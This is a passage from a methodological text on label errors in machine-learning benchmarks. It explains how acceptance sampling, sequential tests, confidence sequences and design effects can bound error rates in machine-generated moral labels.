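*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found that the ranking of image-recognition models was stable overall but hid a reversal. The study looked for errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers judged each flagged item that the team checked. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it. By this standard, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across the test sets.

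The team then compared 34 models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Removing the errors left the overall ranking largely unchanged, but the order almost reversed on the mislabelled photographs alone. There, NASNet agreed best with the original labels but came 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the labels. The mislabelled photographs made up only about 3% of the test set used for the comparison, too few to change the overall order. If the share had been about 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50.

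At higher error rates, correcting the labels can change the main ranking of models. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) re-examined 160 items from each of four datasets in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* The datasets record whether a generated text is consistent with its source, and their label error rates ranged from 6.2% to 21.2%. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on other items from the same datasets, ranked second of nine models under the original labels but eighth under the corrected ones. GPT-4 rose from third to first.

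DeBERTa-v3 went from being 3 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 (76% against 73%) to 10 points less accurate (73% against 83%), a shift of 13 points. The average error rate across the four datasets was about 13%, so the largest possible shift was about 26 points, twice the actual one. DeBERTa-v3 had probably learned some of the labels' mistakes in training. Training on such labels doesn't always have this effect. Another DeBERTa model, which had already learned a related task, kept its accuracy of 87% and only dropped from first place to second.

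Part of the language models' gain may come from how Nahum and colleagues chose labels to correct. Their two experts re-examined only the items on which a group of language models, including GPT-4, disagreed with the original label. A wrong label stayed if the group agreed with it. Every correction therefore changed a label to the group's answer, which may have inflated GPT-4's measured accuracy.

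In both studies, people or older methods had produced the labels, and the models that had learned from them gained an unfair advantage. With machine-made moral labels, the labelling model and models related to it are the most likely to gain this advantage.

### Error rates in recent audits

Audits of benchmarks for coding, mathematics and reasoning have found error rates far above the tolerances in the table. Zhou and colleagues' audit is the easiest to interpret because they drew a random sample. Two doctoral students independently reviewed 200 of BIRD's 1,534 tasks, and two professors settled their disagreements. They found 68 wrong answers, or 34%, which gives a Wilson interval of 28% to 41%. BIRD's maintainers ran their own expert review in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors remained afterward.

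Other audits of BIRD or parts of it have reported error rates of 6.9%, 50.1% and 52.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread to different methods and definitions of an error. An error tolerance therefore means little unless the team also states which human standard it measures errors against.

Many auditors save time by using models to choose which items people review. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* to make "platinum" benchmarks, which are clean enough for a perfect model to score 100%. They gave questions from subsets of 15 existing benchmarks to several language models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the given answer. They removed 86 of 250 questions from one reading-comprehension subset but none from two of the three logic subsets. These counts are lower bounds on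 the number of flawed questions, because they did not inspect questions where every model's answer matched the given one.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of all tasks). In a separate review, software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in this way. If reviewers had checked a random sample of 59 of them and found no errors, they could have ruled out an error rate of 5% or more in that group, which would have limited the missed errors to about 22.

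Unflagged items can contain many errors. When Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to review some ImageNet photographs that their program had not flagged, about 16% had wrong labels. This raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. The problem may be worse for machine-made moral labels, because a language model looking for mistakes is likely to miss the ones it would make itself, which are also the errors that distort rankings most.

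A high error rate does not always change the ranking of models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June after a human review, which together made up 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a digital agency, reports that all scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly the same.

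FrontierMath's ranking may have stayed stable despite errors in its answer key because a wrong answer to a hard mathematics problem is usually a number or formula that no model would produce. Every model that solves the problem loses a point, and no model gains an undeserved one. A moral label has only a few options, so a wrong label often matches the answer some models would give. FrontierMath's stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a moral benchmark with the same error rate would rank models correctly.

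None of these audits covers a moral dataset. The closest comparison is Zhang and colleagues' check of their own benchmark, whose main finding held despite an error rate of 9.6%. How much error is tolerable should depend on the conclusion people want to draw.

### Choosing a tolerance for each use

For ranking models, a sensible tolerance for the error rate is half the smallest gap worth reporting if any tested model is closely related to the labelling model, and a looser one is reasonable otherwise. The top systems on BIRD are 1 to 3 points apart, and reporting a 1-point gap would require an error rate below 0.5%, nearly seventy times lower than the rate in Zhou and colleagues' sample. A team that cannot reach its tolerance could still publish its benchmark and treat two models as tied if their scores differ by less than twice the upper bound on the error rate. Label errors add to the ordinary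 uncertainty from testing models on a limited number of items.

The error rate can be higher when reporting one model's score, because label errors can move a single score by at most *e* in either direction. But it should still be small compared with the model's failure rate. Vendrow and colleagues found that for most of their 15 benchmarks, label errors and badly written questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. If a model disagrees with 5% of a moral benchmark's labels, an error rate of 2% could explain two fifths of the disagreements, and an error rate of 5% could explain all of them.

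Removing doubtful items, as Vendrow and colleagues did, works well for arithmetic. In a moral benchmark, it could remove the contested dilemmas the benchmark was meant to cover. A high score on the remaining items would then show only that the model gets the easy cases right.

Some researchers use machine-made labels to estimate how often a value appears, such as the share of dilemmas in a collection that involve care. Errors can cancel in these estimates. If a model labels ten care items as liberty and ten liberty items as care, 20 labels are wrong but both totals are right. If all the errors go in one direction, the estimated share is wrong by the full error rate, *e*. For a value that makes up 30% of the labels, an error rate of 2% means the true share is between 28% and 32%, which is good enough for most purposes. For a value that makes up 3%, the same error rate means the true share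 could be anywhere from 1% to 5%.

The error rate allowed for a rare value therefore has to be a small fraction of that value's share of the labels. Estimating a 3% share to within a tenth of its size requires an error rate of no more than 0.3%, and people would have to check about 1,000 labels to show that, even if they found no errors. Comparisons between values are also more sensitive to errors. If care appears in 30% of the labels and fairness in 26%, mistaking fairness for care in 2% of all the labels is enough to produce the whole difference.

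Scores for individual moral topics need their own error limits, because errors may be concentrated in one topic. If a topic contains a tenth of the labels, an overall error rate of 2% could mean a 20% error rate in that topic and none elsewhere.

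## Accepting or rejecting a dataset by a fixed rule

Before reviewers check any labels, a team that has chosen a tolerance can also set a rule for accepting the dataset. This rule, called a sampling plan, consists of a sample size, *n*, and the largest number of errors, *c*, at which the team accepts the dataset. Under the plan (93, 1), for example, reviewers check 93 labels, and the team accepts the dataset if they find at most one error.

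Engineers call this acceptance sampling. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed it at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s for telephone equipment, which factories made in large lots of similar pieces. Inspecting every piece was often too expensive, and a small share of faulty pieces did little harm if later stages caught them. According to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982), the method spread during the Second World War because of the need to assure the quality of wartime material.

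### Consumer's risk and producer's risk

A random sample may contain unusually few errors, leading the team to accept a bad dataset, or unusually many, leading it to reject a good one. Consumer's risk is the chance that a plan accepts a dataset whose error rate is exactly at the tolerance. If the error rate is higher, the chance of acceptance is lower. Producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects a dataset with an acceptably low error rate, and it is defined only once the team specifies that rate.

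The binomial sum used to calculate the upper bound also gives both risks. P(accept) is the chance of finding *c* or fewer errors in a random sample of *n* labels from a large dataset with a true error rate of *p*.

Let *p*₁ be an acceptable error rate and *p*₂ the tolerance, with *p*₁ below *p*₂. Let α be the largest producer's risk the team will take and β the largest consumer's risk. The plan then has to satisfy two inequalities:

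P(accept) ≥ 1 − α when *p* = *p*₁

P(accept) ≤ β when *p* = *p*₂

Between *p*₁ and *p*₂ lies the indifference zone, where the team makes no promise about the outcome.

A plan's operating characteristic curve plots P(accept) against the true error rate. The table shows points on the curves of three plans. The figures for (52, 3) come from *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute.

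| True error rate | Accepted by (59, 0) | Accepted by (181, 4) | Accepted by (52, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 30% | 70% | 98% |
| 3% | 17% | 37% | 93% |
| 4% | 9% | 15% | 85% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 0.2% | less than 0.1% | 22% |

Only a review of every label gives the ideal curve, which stays at 100% up to the tolerance and then drops straight to zero. The plans (59, 0) and (181, 4) protect users equally well against a dataset with 5% errors, but they differ in how often they accept good datasets. The plan (52, 3) would accept a dataset with a 5% error rate about three times out of four, though it may look reasonable because three errors in 52 labels is close to 5%.

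With a tolerance of 5% and a consumer's risk of 5%, a plan accepts a dataset exactly when the one-sided upper bound on its error rate is 5% or lower. Acceptance sampling therefore needs no new evidence from the reviewers. It adds only the steps of committing to the rule in advance and calculating how often good datasets will be rejected.

### Finding the smallest plan

The two inequalities have no simple formula as their solution, but a short search finds the smallest sample that satisfies both. Klie and colleagues, who brought acceptance sampling to data labelling, describe the procedure:

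1. Start with no errors allowed (*c* = 0).
2. Find the largest sample that keeps the producer's risk within its limit. A larger sample gives a good dataset more chances to show an error.
3. Find the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit. A smaller one would let too many bad datasets through.
4. If the smallest sample from step 3 is no larger than the largest from step 2, use it.
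5. Otherwise, allow one more error and return to step 2.

Suppose a team wants to accept datasets with 1% errors and reject those with 5%, with at most a 5% chance of a wrong decision in each case. The table shows the search for a sampling plan that meets these limits, and its last two columns show how often a plan with the smallest sample would reject a fairly good dataset.

| Errors allowed | Largest sample for the producer's risk | Smallest sample for the consumer's risk | Rejected at a 1% error rate | Rejected at a 2% error rate |
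|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 59 | 45% | 70% |
| 1 | 35 | 93 | 24% | 56% |
| 2 | 82 | 124 | 13% | 45% |
| 3 | 137 | 153 | 7% | 37% |
| 4 | 198 | 181 | 4% | 30% |

If the rule allows no errors, the sample must contain at least 59 labels to protect users but at most 5 to protect the team, so no sample size meets both requirements. Both can first be met when the rule allows four errors. The answer is therefore (181, 4), a sample of 181 labels with at most four errors allowed.

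At a tolerance of 5%, no plan with 50 labels works, because even a sample that size with no errors doesn't rule out a 5% error rate. A team that checks 100 labels can allow one error, with 150 it can allow two, and with 200 it can allow four. A sample of 200 is enough to separate a 1% error rate from a 5% one fairly reliably, but separating 2% from 5% takes about 400 labels if both risks are to stay at 5%. Stricter tolerances require more labels. At a tolerance of 1%, a plan that allows four errors needs about 910.

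The zero-error plan requires the fewest checks, and it is a sound choice for a team that expects almost no errors. But a dataset with 1% errors has a roughly even chance of passing. The team learns very little from a failure, since one error in 59 labels is consistent with both an excellent dataset and a poor one.

Whether a larger sample is worthwhile depends on how much work a rejection causes. In the original method, inspectors who rejected a lot examined every remaining piece and replaced the faulty ones. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) compares plans for lots of 1,000 pieces with a tolerance of 3%, a consumer's risk of 10% and a usual defect rate of 0.45%. A plan with 75 pieces and no defects allowed rejects 29% of these lots and requires an average of 340 inspections per lot, including the full inspections of rejected lots. A plan with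 170 pieces and two defects allowed rejects only 4% and averages 205. With still larger samples, the sample itself accounts for most of the inspections, and a plan with 325 pieces and six defects allowed averages 325.

A team that would have to read all 33,000 of its labels after a failure should therefore prefer a larger sample and a low producer's risk. If it can easily discard the labels and generate better ones, a small sample may be more sensible, although repeated attempts create another problem.

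### The chance that an accepted dataset is bad

Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a dataset if it is bad. A user usually wants to know the chance that an accepted dataset is bad, which also depends on how many of the datasets submitted for checking are bad. A consumer's risk of 5% therefore does not mean that 5% of accepted datasets are bad.

The share of accepted datasets that are bad depends on how many were bad before checking, even when the consumer's risk stays the same. Suppose teams use the plan (59, 0) to check 1,000 datasets, each with an error rate of either 1% (good) or 5% (bad). The consumer's risk, which is the chance that the plan accepts a bad dataset, is just under 5%. If 100 of the datasets are bad, the plan accepts about 5 of them and about 497 good ones, so 1% of the accepted datasets are bad. If 900 are bad, it accepts about 44 bad datasets and 55 good ones, so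 44% of the accepted datasets are bad. If all 1,000 are bad, every accepted dataset is bad.

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, made the same distinction. They acknowledged that a buyer would prefer a limit on the share of delivered lots that are bad. But that share depends on how often the factory makes bad lots, and its past rate may not continue. They therefore defined consumer's risk as the chance that a bad lot passes inspection, because they could guarantee a limit on that chance without knowing anything about the factory.

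Klie and colleagues also define the risk this way, but then write that an accepted batch has an error rate below *p*₁ "with a chance of β". Taken literally, this means that with a consumer's risk of 10%, an accepted batch's error rate has only a 10% chance of being below *p*₁. β alone does not determine that chance.

Dodge and Romig also describe a guarantee that covers what users receive. If inspectors fully correct every lot they reject, the average defect rate across all lots stays below a calculable limit, because they almost always reject very bad lots and then correct them. For the plan (52, 3), NIST puts the highest average at about 3.7%, which occurs when incoming lots have 6% defects. A team that labels data in many batches could use this guarantee if it reads every label in the rejected batches. The guarantee is of little help to someone using a single benchmark, which may be much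 worse than the average.

### Checking in stages

Sometimes the first few dozen labels make it fairly obvious whether to accept a dataset. In double sampling, reviewers therefore check labels in up to two stages. The team accepts the dataset if the first sample has very few errors and rejects it if there are many. If the number falls in between, reviewers check a second sample, and the team decides based on the total errors in both.

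In one double-sampling plan, for example, reviewers first check 80 labels. The team accepts the dataset if reviewers find no errors and rejects it if they find more than three. If they find one, two or three, they check another 80, and the team accepts the dataset if the total is at most three. At a tolerance of 5%, the consumer's risk is 4.8%, and the team rejects a dataset with 1% errors 7% of the time. A single-sample plan that checks 153 labels and allows up to three errors has nearly the same risks. When the error rate is 1%, however, reviewers using the double-sampling plan check an average of about 124 labels, because nearly half of the checks end after the first 80.

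Reviewers can check even fewer labels by stopping partway through the additional sample once the errors exceed the limit, which statisticians call curtailment. Dodge and Romig extended the idea to three or more samples, but found that the savings rarely justified the interruptions and the trouble of drawing new samples. That objection is weaker for labels on a screen, where a program can shuffle the items and show them one at a time.

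Sequential sampling goes furthest in this direction, with a decision after every label. It is based on the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in a 1947 book. The test divides the probability of the results so far at the tolerance by their probability at the acceptable rate. This ratio starts at 1. With a tolerance of 5% and an acceptable rate of 1%, each error multiplies it by 5 (0.05/0.01) and each correct label by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99). The team rejects the dataset when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). If α and β are both 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

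Reviewers accept the dataset if the first 72 labels are all correct, and each error postpones acceptance by about 40 labels. They reject it if they find two errors in the first 8 labels or three in the first 48. If the true error rate is 1%, they read roughly 110 labels on average, compared with 181 for the single-sample plan with the same limits on risk. The test takes longest when the true rate is in the indifference zone, because the ratio can fluctuate for a long time without reaching either threshold. Teams therefore usually set a maximum sample size.

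### How much staged checking saves

Klie and colleagues compared these methods under strict and relaxed requirements. Their calculations use the hypergeometric model for batches of 1,000 labels.

| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable error rate | 1% | 2% |
| Tolerance | 3% | 5% |
| Producer's risk | 1% | 5% |
| Consumer's risk | 10% | 20% |
| Smallest single-sample plan, recalculated | (360, 7) | (175, 6) |

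The plans in the last row differ from those that Klie and colleagues print, which are (428, 8) for the strict settings and (425, 8) for the relaxed ones. The printed plans are probably mistaken, because their sample sizes are almost equal, yet they write that relaxing the requirements can halve the sample. Solving the two inequalities for 1,000 labels gives sample sizes of 360 and 175, which fits that claim.

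Acceptance sampling can require fewer labels than a confidence interval. Sequential sampling with a maximum size needed the fewest, about half as many as an interval. Full double sampling usually needed at least as many labels as a single sample, and was worthwhile only with curtailment.

The 50% figure depends on how narrow the interval must be. Klie and colleagues required a margin of ±1 percentage point under the strict settings and ±2 points under the relaxed ones. Estimating a rate that precisely is harder than telling 1% from 3%, and a team that accepted a wider interval would save less by switching. The comparison is most relevant to teams that only need to accept or reject a dataset. A researcher who wants to know how label errors affect a model's score still needs an estimate, and stopping early leaves fewer labels to base it on.

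Klie and colleagues also simulated 1,000 checks with each plan on two datasets in which earlier audits had identified the errors. In CoNLL 2003, which marks names in news text, 217 of 3,380 sentences (6.42%) contained an error. This rate exceeds both tolerances, and almost every check rejected the dataset. Sequential sampling needed 92 labels on average under the strict settings, because errors turned up quickly.

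IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, had 499 errors in 24,799 items (2.01%). Under the strict settings, this rate is in the middle of the indifference zone, and the checks gave inconsistent results. Under the relaxed settings, it is almost exactly the acceptable rate, and most checks accepted the dataset. Sequential sampling under the relaxed settings needed about 155 labels on average with a maximum sample size and about 620 without one.

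For a dataset the size of IMDB, a single-sample plan with 226 labels and up to 8 allowed errors satisfies both inequalities under the relaxed settings. Sequential sampling saves nearly a third of the labels compared with this plan, and about half compared with the 305-label plan that Klie and colleagues report. Saving nearly a third is still worthwhile, especially when experts do the reviewing, but the figure comes from simulations in which the errors were already known. Klie and colleagues say the methods still need to be tried in real labelling projects.

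### Trying again until the check passes

These guarantees all apply to a single check carried out as planned. When a moral dataset fails, a team will naturally revise the labelling prompt, generate new labels and draw a fresh sample, and it can do this again if the new labels fail too. Even if each check follows a good plan, the consumer's risk is much higher for the whole process than for a single check.

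Suppose the error rate stays at the tolerance despite the revisions. With a consumer's risk of 5%, each check has a 95% chance of correctly rejecting the dataset. The chance that all five checks in a series reject it is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the chance that at least one accepts it is 23%. With ten checks, that chance rises to 40%. A publication that describes only the successful check would still report a consumer's risk of 5%.

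The effect is strongest when the error rate is near the tolerance. A dataset whose error rate stayed at 8% would have only about a 4% chance of passing the plan (59, 0) at least once in five attempts. Repairing a failed dataset is good practice, and if the new prompts are better, a later pass may well be deserved. But someone who sees only the final result cannot tell whether the labels improved or the team got lucky.

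Factories that followed Dodge and Romig's procedure inspected every item in a rejected lot, so nobody could draw another sample from it in the hope of a better result.

Extending the sample is a less obvious kind of retry. A team plans to check 59 labels, finds one error and continues to 93, where one error is allowed. If another error appears, it continues to 124, then 153 and finally 181. Each plan has a consumer's risk of 5% when used alone. But a dataset with 5% errors has five opportunities to pass, and the chance that it passes at one of them is about 12%, more than double the stated risk. The chance would be higher still with five separate samples, because here the later counts include the earlier labels.

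Double and sequential sampling also involve looking at the results early, but their limits allow for the extra looks. In the double-sampling example, a dataset passes early only if 80 checked labels contain no errors, whereas a single-sample plan would accept it after 59 labels with no errors.

### Keeping the guarantee after several attempts

The simplest remedy is to keep a final sample untouched. While developing the prompt, the team can check as many labels as it likes and fix any mistakes it finds. It then freezes the prompt, generates the final labels and draws a new random sample for the official check. Because there is only one official check, the consumer's risk stays at the level set in the plan. The sample should exclude items the team used to improve the prompt, since their labels are likely to be better than the rest. Strictly speaking, the result then covers only the remaining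 items.

A final check works only if the team is prepared for it to fail. If the check fails, the team could review the whole dataset or publish it with the observed error rate. If the team instead revises the prompt and draws another "final" sample, it is retrying again.

Teams that expect several attempts can divide the risk between them. Five attempts with a consumer's risk of 1% each have a combined risk of at most 5%. At a tolerance of 5%, lowering the risk per attempt from 5% to 1% raises the smallest clean sample from 59 labels to 90. If the number of attempts is unknown, the team can halve the risk each time, with 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second and so on. The total then stays below 5% however many attempts the team makes. The first four attempts require clean samples of 72, 86, 99 and 113 labels.

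The team has to choose the division before it starts. It also has to count every attempt, including those it abandoned halfway because early results looked bad.

Reviewers have more flexibility if they use a bound that remains valid whenever they stop. An ordinary 95% upper bound is reliable only at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a bound after each label, with at least a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct. Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas have developed confidence sequences for samples drawn without replacement, which is how reviewers check labels.

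One way to build such a bound is to imagine a gambler betting against the claim that the error rate is 5% or more. The gambler starts with one unit of money. Each correct label multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, a gain of about 4%, and each error multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, a loss of 80%. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the expected gain from each label is zero, and if the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. In either case, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. Reviewers can therefore reject the claim once the total reaches 20 units, with a consumer's risk of 5%, even if they watch the total and choose when to stop.

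The factors are the reciprocals of those in Wald's test. A sample with no errors now has to contain 73 labels instead of 59. With one error it needs 113 instead of 93, and with two it needs 153 instead of 124. A team therefore has to check about a fifth to a quarter more labels to be able to extend its sample as often as it likes. That seems reasonable when nobody knows how much reviewing time will be available.

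This freedom applies to only one dataset. If a team generates new labels and starts again with one unit, that is another attempt, and the team still has to divide its risk among its attempts or keep a final sample untouched.

### An ethics benchmark with limits fixed in advance

Few ethics benchmarks specify beforehand what result would count as a failure. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It tests whether language models will help professionals break their own codes of ethics. It contains 3,433 requests that conflict with a clause in one of fifteen Russian-language codes, covering occupations such as notary, nurse and auditor. Each request is paired with a harmless one based on the same scenario. A language model generated the requests, and another model instance judges whether an answer breaks the clause.

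Anichkov and colleagues froze the judge and the generating process before any human labels existed. Specialists then rated 1,860 elements, each a request and a model's answer to it. Three people rated each element, and an adjudicator settled what they left unresolved. This procedure is close to the untouched final sample described above, and it rules out revising the judge until it agrees with the specialists. They acknowledge that a mistake in the frozen prompt stays in all the results.

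For the requests to count as realistic, at most 10% of the ratings on conflicting requests could be "implausible", and at most 30% could be "implausible" or "only partly plausible". The results were 0% and 0.5% of 1,200 elements. The judge had to reach an agreement of at least 0.60 with the specialists' final labels on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It scored 0.894 for whether an answer carried out the request, 0.915 for whether the answer broke the clause, and 0.926 for whether it refused or warned.

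Anichkov and colleagues do not say how likely a bad set of requests would be to pass, so these limits are not a sampling plan. This omission hardly matters for plausibility. The 1,200 elements involve only 279 different requests, but if those were a random sample and none was implausible, the upper bound would still be about 1%. Even if the 0.5% came from six different requests, the upper bound would be about 4%, far below the limit of 30%. But the limits are lenient, since a benchmark in which 29% of the requests were at best partly plausible would have passed under the same rule.

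The limit on agreement is harder to relate to a tolerance because an AC1 of 0.60 can correspond to different error rates. AC1 corrects for chance, and the correction depends on how common each answer is. Anichkov and colleagues also took their agreement thresholds from earlier work that used a different measure, Cohen's kappa, without recalculating them. A team that wanted to limit label errors would do better to set a tolerance for the share of verdicts that the specialists reject.

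Anichkov and colleagues report that three of the eight checks they had declared in advance missed their thresholds. The ranking mainly reflected how often models declined a request, so they withdrew the broader claim that it measured conformity with professional codes. When the judge quoted evidence that an answer violated a prohibition, the quote matched the answer word for word only 62% of the time, against a required 95%, mostly because the judge left out formatting symbols. Removing two fields that described how a request was meant to threaten the clause changed a net 6% of the verdicts, above the limit of 2%.

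## Samples that are not random or not independent

The upper bounds and sampling plans above assume that a team draws its labels at random and independently. A team may learn almost nothing about the rest of the dataset from a sample that is not random. A random sample of related labels is still useful, but it provides less information than the same number of independent labels.

### Why the sample has to be random

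The error rate *p* appears in the formulas because a label drawn at random from the whole dataset has a chance *p* of being wrong. This probability comes from the random draw, so the formulas hold however the mistakes came about and wherever they are in the dataset. When a researcher picks labels by eye, the chance of picking a wrong one may be higher or lower than *p*.

Strictly, every label needs a known chance of selection above zero. The simplest design gives all labels the same chance. A team can also give some labels, such as those on difficult items, a higher chance, as long as it corrects for the unequal chances.

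Suppose a team samples only short items, which have 70% of the labels, because reviewers find long items tiring. The reviewers check 100 random labels from the short items and find no errors. The upper bound on the error rate for short items is 3.0%, but every label on a long item could be wrong, so the upper bound for the whole dataset is about 32% (0.7 × 3.0% + 30%). If the team checked 1,000 labels on short items and found no errors, the bound for the whole dataset would still be above 30%.

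Even this calculation is impossible with a convenience sample, such as the first hundred rows of a file. A hundred correct labels picked this way from a dataset of 10,000 prove only that those hundred are correct. The first hundred rows are probably typical if somebody shuffled the file, but much less likely to be if it is sorted by topic. That is a judgment about the file, which the 95% confidence level does not cover.

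Hand-picked samples are good for finding mistakes. If reviewers find 30 label errors, the dataset has at least 30, and the team can use them to improve its prompt. Programs that flag suspicious labels speed up the search. Klie and colleagues warn that these programs are less suitable for estimating an error rate, because the labels they flag may be unrepresentative, and recommend random sampling instead.

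### What the DailyDilemmas check measured

Chiu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the 1,360 dilemmas in DailyDilemmas and list the values behind each choice. In one, a friend has cooked a dish you dislike. Eating it respects the friend's effort, and refusing it is honest. To test whether the dilemmas resemble real ones, the team drew 30 posts at random from suitable posts on a Reddit forum that collects the most controversial AITA stories. A program then picked the three generated dilemmas whose text was most similar to each post, 90 in all.

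Members of the team then marked each dilemma as similar to its post or not. A dilemma counted as similar if it met any of four criteria, such as sharing the post's conflict or telling a similar story from another person's side. One post came from a father whose wife wanted him to give up his fortnightly Dungeons & Dragons game. For that post, both raters accepted a dilemma about a gamer whose new partner feels neglected, but only one accepted a dilemma about a single parent with two jobs and a troubled child.

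The team classified half of the dilemmas as similar. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 52.6%. The published agreement statistics fit exactly if the raters compared verdicts on the 30 posts instead of the 90 dilemmas, with one rater finding at least one match for 22 posts, the other for 20, and both for 18. If so, because the posts were a random sample, more than two fifths of suitable posts probably have a generated dilemma that both raters would call similar.

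The check does not support such a claim about the dilemmas, because the program could pick a dilemma only if it was close to one of the 30 posts. Dilemmas unlike anything on Reddit had almost no chance of being picked, so the share of all 1,360 that resemble a real post is probably lower than half.

It also gives no bound on label errors, because the raters compared stories and did not judge the value labels. Chiu and colleagues examined the values for five posts, chosen because the generated dilemmas matched them closely. They searched the top-level comments for each value or a related word and found about 60% of the values. The other 40% are not necessarily errors, since commenters may not name every value at stake. If reviewers had drawn 90 dilemmas at random, judged one randomly chosen value label in each and accepted all 90 labels, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 3.3%.

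Wu and colleagues do not report how they chose the dilemmas for their check of value labels, but they chose 120 dilemmas at random to check the quality of their stories. Three researchers rated each of these from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and realism, and the averages were between 4.63 and 4.79.

### Labels that share a story

Even a random sample can contain related labels. One of Wu and colleagues' five-step dilemmas begins with a lost wallet full of cash, which you can keep or return. In the next step, a stranger demands it. Then a distressed person claims the money is for a child's medical treatment, but the name on the identity card doesn't match. That person threatens you, and finally a police officer orders you to give up the wallet. In each of the last four steps, you choose whether to hand it over.

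If the labelling models misidentify the reason for refusing in the second step, they may well repeat the mistake in the next three. A reviewer who rejects one of these labels will probably reject the others. The labels within a step are also linked, because its two actions must have different values. If the models wrongly assign "care" to one action, they cannot assign it to the other, even if it fits better there.

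Whether this affected the check of the value labels depends on whether the 60 dilemmas for each theory supplied 60 labels or 600. Wu and colleagues do not make this clear, because they use "dilemma" to mean either a whole scenario or a single labelled action.

If the published percentages are shares of yes votes, the evaluators probably judged whole scenarios. Three votes on each of 60 labels would make 180 votes, which cannot produce the reported 80.3%, because 144 yes votes would give 80.0% and 145 would give 80.6%. Judging one step from each scenario would make 360 votes, which cannot produce the 83.5% reported for Schwartz's theory. Three votes on each of 600 labels would make 1,800 votes, which can produce both figures. Missing votes or a different way of averaging could also explain the numbers.

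### The design effect

Suppose reviewers check *m* labels in each of *k* randomly chosen scenarios, for a total of *n* = *km* labels. If a wrong label counts as 1 and a correct label as 0, the variance of a single label is *p*(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the correlation between two labels in the same scenario. It is 0 if an error in one does not change the chance of an error in the other, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together.

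The variance of the number of errors in one scenario is the sum of the *m* variances, plus a covariance of *r* *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of labels:

*m* *p*(1 − *p*) + *m*(*m* − 1) *r* *p*(1 − *p*) = *m* *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The scenarios are independent, so their variances add up. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the observed error rate:

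[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The first factor is the variance for *n* independent labels. The second, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, is the design effect, the factor by which related labels inflate the variance. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give an equally precise estimate.

The table applies this to 60 scenarios with ten labels each. The last column shows the two-sided 95% Wilson interval if reviewers reject 20% of the labels, roughly as in Wu and colleagues' check.

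| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 17% to 23% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 316 | 16% to 25% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 214 | 15% to 26% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 109 | 14% to 28% |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 12% to 32% |

Wu and colleagues do not report the correlation. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations within groups are between 0 and 0.20, but the range is very wide. Labels that share a plot may well be more strongly correlated than students who share a seminar.

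A team can estimate *r* from its own spot check if it records which scenario each label came from. With ten independent labels per scenario and an error rate of 20%, the number of errors per scenario has a variance of 1.6 (10 × 0.2 × 0.8). If the observed variance is 4.48, the design effect is 2.8 and *r* is (2.8 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 0.2.

A study without records of group membership can at least try a range of values for the correlation within groups. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation* does this for a survey of 536 people in 12 groups, whose dataset no longer showed who belonged to which group. Because the groups were large, even a correlation of 0.01 reduced the effective sample size to about 373, and a correlation of 0.10 reduced it to about 100.

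Each additional label from the same scenario adds less information than the one before. At a correlation of 0.2, two labels are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, five to 2.8 and ten to 3.6, and no number of labels from one scenario is equivalent to more than 5. Checking two labels in each of 300 scenarios is therefore equivalent to checking 500 independent labels, more than twice the number from checking ten in each of 60, but reviewers have to read five times as many scenarios.

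### Shared templates and seed norms

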